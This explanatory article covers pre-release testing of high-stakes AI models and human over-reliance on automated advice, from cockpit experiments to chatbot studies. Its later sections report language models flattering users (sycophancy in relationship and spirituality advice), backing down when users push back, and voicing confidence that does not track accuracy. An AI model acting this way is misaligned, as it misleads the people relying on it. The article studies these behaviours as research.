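# Testing and peer review of high-stakes AI models before release, and the risk that users treat their outputs as oracles

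## What are the checks, and what does it mean to treat a model as an oracle?

A model is a computer program that turns information about a case into a prediction, a score, a warning or a passage of text. Experts wrote the rules of some older models by hand. Developers build most recent ones with machine learning, fitting the program to many past examples and then running it on new cases. Hospitals use models to catch dangerous prescriptions, employers use them to rank job applicants, and the public asks chatbots all kinds of questions. These chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text to produce text in reply.

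All of these models are sometimes wrong, and people who get advice from a machine often act on it without checking. Developers, researchers and regulators try to keep faulty models out of serious decisions by testing them and reviewing the evidence for them. Psychologists and specialists in human–computer interaction study how people respond to machine advice.

### High-stakes models

A high-stakes model is one whose wrong output can harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. For example, hospital prescribing software compares a doctor's drug order with the patient's record and shows an alert if the combination looks dangerous. If the alert fails to appear, the patient may get a harmful dose. A chatbot becomes high-stakes when someone with chest pain asks it whether to go to the emergency room, since the answer may decide whether that person goes. A legal research tool becomes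 high-stakes when a lawyer asks it for precedents, since it may cite a nonexistent case, complete with a name, court and date, and leave the client's argument unsupported.

The definition depends on consequences, so even a few hand-written rules can make a high-stakes model, while the most capable chatbot is low-stakes when it is writing a birthday poem. The definition also covers more than a list of important industries would. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines "critical sectors" as those where AI failures or misuse pose especially serious risks to public safety, security or governance, such as government decision-making and critical infrastructure. Someone alone at home who asks a chatbot about their chest pain is outside any such sector but has as much to lose.

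Unlike the makers of prescribing software, the makers of a general-purpose chatbot don't know even roughly who will use it or for what. Bengio and colleagues point out that use across many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult.

### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Researchers described it in aviation and healthcare well before chatbots existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pharmacist may read an alert and never check it against the patient's chart. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical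 safety* describes the same habit in clinicians, who accept the system's guidance and stop looking for evidence that would confirm it.

The habit produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from a machine, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with alerts like the one described above, tested for both. Participants could act on a false alarm, or let a dangerous order through because no alert appeared. Errors of omission are easier to overlook afterwards because a missing alert, unlike a false alarm, leaves no record that someone can compare with the facts. Something similar can happen in conversation when a patient lists four symptoms, the chatbot's reply covers three, and the patient stops worrying about the fourth.

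Reliance is whether a person accepts, changes or rejects an output, while trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on machines for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or reducing workload. A nurse on a full ward may think poorly of an alert system and still obey it because overriding an alert means typing a justification, while a lawyer who thinks highly of a research tool may still look up every case because the firm requires it. Using a trust questionnaire to estimate reliance would give the wrong result for both.

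Over-reliance means accepting outputs that the person should have rejected or checked. Two common forms, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, are adopting a wrong output and delegating a task to a system when delegation is undesirable. By the definition used here, a lawyer who files ten unchecked citations has over-relied even if all ten turn out to be genuine. The term describes conduct, whatever its cause, and does not imply laziness, since someone with forty alerts to clear in an hour may not have time to check them.

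The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which people ignore correct advice, perhaps because they once saw the system make a mistake. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow a system's advice "algorithm aversion". Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which requires some way of telling them apart. People who have no way to do this can only choose how often to follow the system. Whether they should always follow it depends on how many errors people catch and how many they add by overriding it.

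### Oracle use

Treating a model as an oracle means asking it for a verdict and taking its answer as authoritative, instead of using that answer to inform one's own judgment. The comparison comes from medicine and predates chatbots.

In the early 1970s a group at the University of Pittsburgh began to build INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that a single case typically took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor translated the patient's history and test results into the program's own vocabulary of findings, typed them in, and watched while the program worked towards a diagnosis. Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, came to think this was the wrong way to help. Few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is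 difficult, and they usually need less than a complete diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990) titled their paper *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*.

The successor program, Quick Medical Reference, was a toolkit built on the same medical knowledge. A doctor could ask which diseases have findings that closely resemble those of acute gout and get a list within seconds. A doctor could also enter their own diagnosis and have the program criticize it by listing which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and which unrecorded ones would be worth looking for next. The full consultation remained available as one of the toolkit's three levels. Whether a program is used as an oracle therefore depends on how someone asks a question and treats the answer, since the same body of knowledge can support either way of working.

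*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It sorts requests into four tasks and gives two versions of each, one that treats the model as an oracle and one that leaves the judgment to the user. The examples below are adapted from the paper.

| Task | Request for a verdict | Request for material |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Does this text mean she is upset? | What are a few ways to read this text? |
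| Judging conduct | Was my manager unfair to criticize me? | What would affect whether the criticism was fair? |
| Choosing an action | Plan my evening for me. | What are some options for my evening? |
| Writing | Write to my professor for an extension. | Make the email I drafted more concise. |

Their definition covers only subjective personal questions. The wider sense used here also includes factual ones, because the distinction applies to them fairly well. A patient who asks "Do I need to go to the emergency room?" is asking for a verdict, while one who asks "Which symptoms, together with chest pain, would make this an emergency?" is asking for information they can use. A frightened patient may still want the verdict, though, and a good answer to the second question may amount to one.

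Cheng and colleagues classify the prompts that people type, which is practical with many thousands of conversations, but a prompt does not show what the person did next. Someone can ask for a bare verdict and then check it carefully, or ask for five options and take whichever comes first. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, describes the whole sequence. Participants typically said they worked out their own view of a case and only then consulted a language model to test it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. That is a good description of using a model without treating it as an oracle, though it is the trainees' own account of their habits.

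Software engineers also use "oracle" to mean whatever decides whether a program has passed a test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviews research on that subject, which doesn't directly concern how users treat a model's outputs.

### The checks, in order

A pre-release evaluation is any test of a model's abilities, errors or risks before users get it. Checks continue after release. The steps below are in their usual order, though some models skip several and others go through them in a different sequence.

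The developer tests the model first, while it is still being built. For a prediction tool, the standard test is internal validation, in which the developer sets aside part of the data before training, runs the finished model on that part, and compares its outputs with what happened. For a language model, the developer mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks also allow comparison between models. Many developers add red-teaming, in which people or automated systems act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail.

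The INTERNIST-1 team worked this way decades ago. Miller describes how the team tested each new disease entry on an artificial textbook case, then on difficult published cases, and re-ran the textbook cases every few years to check that later changes hadn't made the program worse. When it missed a diagnosis, the team corrected the program's medical knowledge only if the published literature supported the correction. Without that rule, the program could have improved only on the test cases.

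Every such test raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A high score on multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing examination shows that a model is good at answering such questions, but it does not settle whether the model can advise a patient who describes the symptoms badly and leaves one out.

External validation comes next, before or after release. The developer, or preferably another team, tests the model on data from people, places or periods not used to build it. A model fitted to one hospital's records may depend on quirks of that hospital, such as which patients its doctors send for a scan, and internal validation cannot expose this because the held-out records have the same quirks. A mismatch between the training data and the cases a model later handles is called distributional shift. *Artificial intelligence,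 bias and clinical safety* warns that a model may keep making confident but wrong predictions when given unfamiliar input.

In a prospective trial with users, researchers give some participants the model and others the usual tools, then follow what they decide and what happens afterwards. "Prospective" means that the researchers fix the plan before collecting the cases, instead of going back over old records. The trial tests the person and the model together, and it can take place before general release or during a limited introduction. Bengio and colleagues use the related term "field-testing" for evaluating a system's performance and impact in a real operational environment.

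In peer review, independent experts chosen by a journal or conference read a manuscript about a model and judge whether the methods were sound and whether the results support the claims. They usually do not run the model. Their review comes after the tests that the manuscript reports, and for a commercial product it may come long after release, or never.

Independent evaluation is testing of the model itself by a body that neither built nor sells it, such as a university group, a non-profit or a government institute. Before release, the developer has to grant access. After release, outsiders can test whatever the public can use, and sometimes more if the developer cooperates.

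An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. Some organizations also speak of internal audits, which Bengio and colleagues include in their definition. Auditors may examine documents, interview staff and repeat some tests, before release or at intervals afterwards. Unlike evaluators, who measure how the model performs, auditors check whether the developer did what the standard requires. If the standard deals mainly with procedures, a developer can pass an audit with a mediocre model.

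Monitoring after release is the last check, and it continues as long as the model is in use. The developer, the organization that uses the model, or a regulator collects complaints and incident reports and tracks whether performance changes as users and cases change.

Human oversight is often discussed alongside these tests, but it is a requirement rather than a test. A person must be able to understand, question and override a system's output. A hospital can formally meet this requirement by having a doctor sign off every recommendation, but automation bias may lead the doctor to approve recommendations without questioning them.

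### Wrong outputs and the people who act on them

A wrong output causes harm only when a person or procedure acts on it. A missing alert counts as an output here, since it can mislead as badly as a false one. A pharmacist who notices that an alert is mistaken and dismisses it loses a few seconds, while obeying every alert without reading it does no harm until one is mistaken. A procedure can also act on an output without a person, as when an agency's software stops a benefit payment once a fraud score passes a threshold.

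Most of the checks reduce the number of wrong outputs, or at least help people estimate how many to expect. None of them eliminates errors in a model that handles difficult cases, and the harm from the remaining errors depends on what users do with them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs, can lead users to base decisions on those errors.

Testing and reliance also affect each other. A good published score or a certificate gives people a reason, often a fair one, to stop checking. But the score measures average performance under test conditions, while the user has a single case, which may be of a kind the test did not include. So better testing can lower the error rate but also make users less watchful, which raises the share of errors that get through. Telling users to be careful is not enough either, because it does very little for those who can't check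 the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, but a patient has no practical way to check a risk score.

The prospective trial is the only check above that routinely observes both the model's errors and how users respond to them. Monitoring can do so if it records both. A hospital that logs its alerts but not the orders that followed can count the false alarms, but not how many of them doctors followed.

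## Why do people accept automated advice that is wrong?

Much of the early research on this question came from aviation. By the 1990s airliners carried computers that monitored the engines, fuel and route and alerted the crew to problems. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected these computers might create new kinds of human error while removing old ones.

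### The cockpit experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short flights at a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. There were 100 of these events. For half the students, a monitoring aid announced the events and named the button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss an event or give a wrong instruction, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

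On six events the aid gave no announcement. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of those on average, or about two-thirds. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided every one of these errors by looking at another part of the same screen. (Skitka's discussion of the results says that the aided group caught 65% of the unannounced events, but a mean of 2.44 misses works out at 59%.)

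Students who had the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it, because the aid was right on 88 events. But they did much worse than the other students on the 12 events where it failed.

Some professionals make the same kinds of error as students in a laboratory, who have little to lose. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, found this when they tested pilots of "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had never appeared.

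### What might cause the errors

Checking an answer takes much more effort than accepting it. Ibrahim and colleagues link over-reliance to people's limited time and attention. They say people may default to using an output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. If this explanation is right, people should check less when checking is laborious, and most of these errors should disappear when the contrary evidence is already in front of them.

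Skitka tested something close to the second prediction with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The flight computer warned that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this scenario, which gave different reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. They had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also produced no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually not looked for contrary evidence, rather than seen it and dismissed it. This is plausible, but the students had plenty of time and knew exactly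 how reliable each source was, which is rarely true in a cockpit or on a hospital ward.

Another possibility is that people treat the machine as an authority that knows more than they do. If so, they would follow it even after seeing contrary evidence and give its advice more weight than the same advice from a person. The scenarios count against the first prediction. The cockpit experiment gives some support to a weaker version, because students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds.

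Some of what looks like deference to machines may be a readiness to act. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to follow whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated that the reactor should be shut down. Skitka calls this an action bias. It matters here because automated warnings usually call for action.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the laboratory evidence, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey thought both occur when people move their attention from the automated task to others that compete for it. Complacency should then appear mainly when people have several things to do at once, and it did in the experiments they reviewed. Their account also allows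 for people who look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, which would fit the pilots' false memories.

Skitka's results fit the attention account less well. If the aid had freed attention for the joystick task, the aided students should have followed the target more closely, but the difference between the groups was not significant. The two groups also rated the work equally difficult.

People often put in less effort when others share a task, which is known as diffusion of responsibility. A user may treat an automated aid as another member of the crew and feel less responsible for catching problems. If so, people who feel that the machine has taken over part of the job should make more errors, and adding a second person may not help much. In the cockpit experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for errors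 of omission and stronger for errors of commission. However, they answered that question after flying, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

In a further experiment Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Diffusion of responsibility would explain this, although the multiplication must have taken up some of the co-pilots' attention too.

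Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later judgments towards it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. If machine advice works in the same way, a wrong output should do more damage when people see it before forming their own view, and it should shift their answers even when they don't accept it outright. People who answer first may anchor on their own answer instead. The cockpit experiments cannot separate anchoring from the other causes, because students could only press the button or not, which left no way to move partly towards the machine's answer.

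### How large is the effect, and what changes it?

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, covers 74 studies and pools the few that were similar enough to combine. In the pooled results, wrong advice from a clinical decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The increase is relative, so if clinicians make 20 wrong decisions in 100 cases without the system, they would make about 25 if it gave wrong advice in every case.

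The gap in the cockpit experiment was much wider, but students without the aid hardly ever missed those events. Clinicians make a fair number of mistakes without help, which leaves less room for a large relative increase. Goddard and colleagues also note that most studies find that clinicians perform better overall with such a system, just as the students did with the monitoring aid.

A heavy workload makes these errors more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks to do at once, and they are at the end of a shift. The effort and attention accounts both predict this pattern, so it does not help much in choosing between them. Time pressure should have a similar effect.

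The evidence on expertise is mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade press, describes two opposing effects. People become more confident in their own decisions with experience and rely less on technology, but familiarity with a technology can also desensitize them, so that they doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists less accurate, though beginners' accuracy fell more.

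Those radiologists had also started with ten correct suggestions in a row, which the experimenters included to make the system credible. Early success like this gives people a reason to rely on a system before they have seen how it fails.

Results on accountability seem to depend on how people come to feel accountable. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which participants showed less automation bias when they were made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on their pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. One explanation is that professional pilots already feel answerable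 for their flights, so an experimenter can't add much. The link between feeling accountable and checking more is only a correlation, and conscientious people may be more likely to do both.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Most of these experiments used small groups from one country. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a national security task in which they had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, all partly hidden. In most rounds they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.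 They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. They did so more often in harder rounds and when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested. For AI advice, the description mattered mainly to people who already had fairly high trust in AI. Participants favored the machine over the person, as the authority account predicts, only among advisers described as still in testing. Among those described as well tested, participants switched most often for the human analyst.

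Participants who were more confident in their own ability were less likely to switch answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25% for people with higher scores, and fell to 16% for people with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

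These figures only partly measure over-reliance, because they count switches to right answers as well as switches to wrong ones. The average participant got 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options, so taking advice was sensible for many people.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original sample. They analysed right and wrong advice separately. When the AI advice was wrong and the aircraft was clear enough to check, they estimate that cadets had an 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in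 testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and combat decisions, which Kahn and colleagues think may explain the result. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, but the experiment can't show which part of the cadets' background made the difference.

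### When people reject good advice

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of the Patriot, an American air-defense missile, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

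Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied disuse of automated advice in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had first seen how far off the model's forecasts were were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

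In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to make an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answer. Participants moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

Differences between the two sets of experiments explain much of the disagreement. Dietvorst and his colleagues found aversion among people who had watched the model make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants generally had not seen the algorithm err. Logg and her colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of someone else's. National-security professionals who make forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which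 made them less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a general model that covers these cases, in which reliance depends on how likely people think the machine is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake.

It's less clear whether people more often follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But this figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592 trials for the 702 members of the public, which is about the number of easier rounds in which that group received any AI advice.

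Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person, because aversion depends on noticing a mistake. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments saw each forecast next to the true result, but Skitka's students often didn't look at the gauge that would have exposed the error. A doctor may stop using a program after it suggests pregnancy for a male patient, yet trust for years a program that regularly sets one drug's dose slightly too low.

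## What do language models add to the problem?

People lose confidence in an aid once they notice its mistakes, but a language model's mistakes are often hard to notice. A pharmacist can check a drug alert, which is one short message about one prescription, against the chart. A chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long and correct except for one clause. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models imitate the signs of expertise, such as citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and present invented facts in the same fluent language as true ones. A person who can write a clear page about kidney disease has probably studied it, but a language model can produce such a page about almost anything, so good writing is a poor guide to whether its facts are right.

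Chatbots are also harder to test than older decision aids because they have no fixed task, and users can't tell from the screen whether anyone has tested the model on the subject they are asking about. Someone who has had fifty good recipes from a chatbot may expect a good answer about a drug dose, though the recipes are no evidence that it can give one.

### An answer to every question

A chatbot is available at any hour and replies to nearly everything. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 regular users why they took personal questions to a chatbot. Availability was the most common reason, chosen by 81%, and 65% said using a chatbot was faster or easier than asking a person.

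People seem more likely to think they know enough to answer a question when they can consult a language model. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline any question. The researchers chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the model declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%.

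In a later experiment, access to the model raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they consulted the model a little less and got 17% right, but they still declined to answer only 2% of the questions. In the last experiment, participants saw the advice without asking for it, much as people using search engines now see AI summaries. With no money at stake, they answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without the advice and 1% of the time with it.

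This was a harsh test because the advice was almost always wrong, whereas some newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments also compared AI advice with no advice, so advice from a confident friend might have had the same effect, though few people have a friend who will answer every question they think of.

The answers also tend to be less cautious when people ask what to do. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six scenarios in which the use of generative AI was associated with some result in an organization, but the evidence was too weak to show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgment and explained why in between 91.7% and 100% of their responses, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice on the same figures, they did so in only 6.7%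 to 18.3%. Adding one follow-up sentence that asked the model to reconsider the causal relationship restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases, so the models were able to give the warning. This is a working paper by one author on one subject. It counted a response as cautious only if it admitted the gap in evidence, named specific problems and proposed further checks, so a brief caveat would probably not have counted.

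*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) used hundreds of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images to check whether model outputs from 2022 to 2025 included disclaimers that the model is no substitute for medical advice. Morton, in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, reports that such disclaimers declined significantly and are now rare. The researchers fear that patients will overestimate the models as a result. That is plausible, but counting disclaimers doesn't test it, and people may ignore a warning that comes with every answer.

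### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model's confident tone does harm mainly when the model is wrong. Researchers use the term "calibration" for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore costs 0.81, while a wrong answer at 30% costs only 0.09. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would average 0.1875.

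The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A Brier score worse than a random guesser's doesn't prove that a model is overconfident, because the score also depends on accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's higher score does prove poor calibration.

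The dependence on accuracy may also explain why the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differ between two tests. It was the most accurate model in *ConfidenceBench*, but in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), which used chemistry questions, its confidence stayed near the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 did well in both tests. On the chemistry questions, it was right 83.8% of the time and its average confidence was also 83.8%.

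Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested some newer models. On a chart-reading quiz, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.9% confidence and got 97.1% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence but got only 84.3% right. In a harder test, six models had to search a folder of financial documents full of irrelevant files. They got between 67.5% and 80.5% right, and Sánchez reports that their stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The harder test had only 41 questions, and an audit showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the scoring program judged the answers.

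Calibration therefore varies with the model and the task, so a user who has learned how often "95% sure" turns out to be right in one setting can't assume the same rate in another. *ConfidenceBench* and Sánchez's tests both required models to state their confidence as a number, but most users never see one and have only the tone of the answer to go by. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research that traces the confident tone partly to training, because developers tune models on people's preferences and people prefer answers that sound certain.

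### How people respond to expressed doubt

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes studies that found that conveying uncertainty can make people rely less on a model. The effect depends on how the model expresses uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* cites an experiment in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because it made the model seem honest.

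*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared ways of marking uncertainty in an AI's answers at different levels of detail. Marking individual words or parts of words made participants agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. They may have assumed the unmarked words were reliable. Marking the relations within an answer did not make participants agree more, but they clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have relied on the model's own uncertainty markings instead of checking other sources.

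Citations have a similar weakness, because a reader who doesn't open the source can't tell whether it supports the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews evidence that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but also that citations can raise trust even when the sources give the claim little support.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or candor. A chatbot's answer depends on everything the user has typed, including their side of a quarrel and any hint of the answer they want, whereas a prescribing alert does not depend on what the doctor hopes to hear. The chatbot's reply fits only the user's description of their situation, but it seems to fit the situation itself closely.

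Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's chatbot what to do in their lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic used these patterns to train a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. These are the company's own figures, and another Claude model did the grading. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

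How a model responds to pushback matters because objecting is one of the few ways a user can check an answer within the conversation. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to back down when the next prompt flatly contradicted it. Gemini 3 Pro was much steadier. If a model backs down when a user's objection is mistaken, the user leaves with their original error and what looks like a second opinion supporting it. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the error starts with the user.

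Users may not object to sycophancy. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted that model more, rated its responses higher and were more likely to say they would use it again. The model that gave worse advice would therefore get higher satisfaction scores.

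### How often people ask for a verdict

To measure how often people use language models as oracles on personal questions, Cheng and colleagues named the role the model plays in each kind of request. The examples are theirs, lightly shortened.

| Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Why do I keep procrastinating? | Contextualizer | List common reasons for procrastination. |
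| Evaluator | Am I unreasonable for setting this boundary? | Deliberator | How might different people see this boundary? |
| Decision-maker | What should my fitness goals be? | Strategist | What are some ways to identify fitness goals? |
| Ghost-writer | Write a text telling her I can't make it. | Editor | Make my draft warmer but still firm. |

They applied these labels to prompts from two public collections: 60,376 from WildChat, sent to ChatGPT models between February 2023 and May 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026. Most prompts fitted none of the eight roles. Among the rest, users wanted a verdict in more than 90% of the questions about people's motives or about right and wrong. Requests for help choosing an action or writing something were divided fairly evenly.

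Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, assigned the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with two human annotators at 0.71 and 0.65, about as well as they agreed with each other. That is adequate for comparing large groups of prompts, though many individual labels must be debatable. The coding rule counted only explicit requests, so the true rates are probably higher. For example, "I am feeling sad" did not count, even if the person hoped to be told what to do.

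In WildChat, the interpreter and evaluator roles made up a growing share of personal questions, while the strategist role's share shrank. Only the rise in interpreter requests remained significant when Cheng and colleagues counted all prompts. WildChat ends in May 2024 and ThoughtTrace is a single snapshot, so the evidence for a trend up to 2026 comes mainly from private histories.

Fifty-two people in the United States donated labels for 140,834 messages they had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle requests rose steadily as a share of their personal questions (the correlation with time was 0.80). They also rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, but that trend was not statistically significant. Some of the change may reflect who was in the data, because the earliest three months contain only 82 messages from three people, compared with 23,714 from all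 52 in the latest period. The models also changed over those years. The donors were unusual in that each had at least 50 past conversations and was willing to submit them for analysis.

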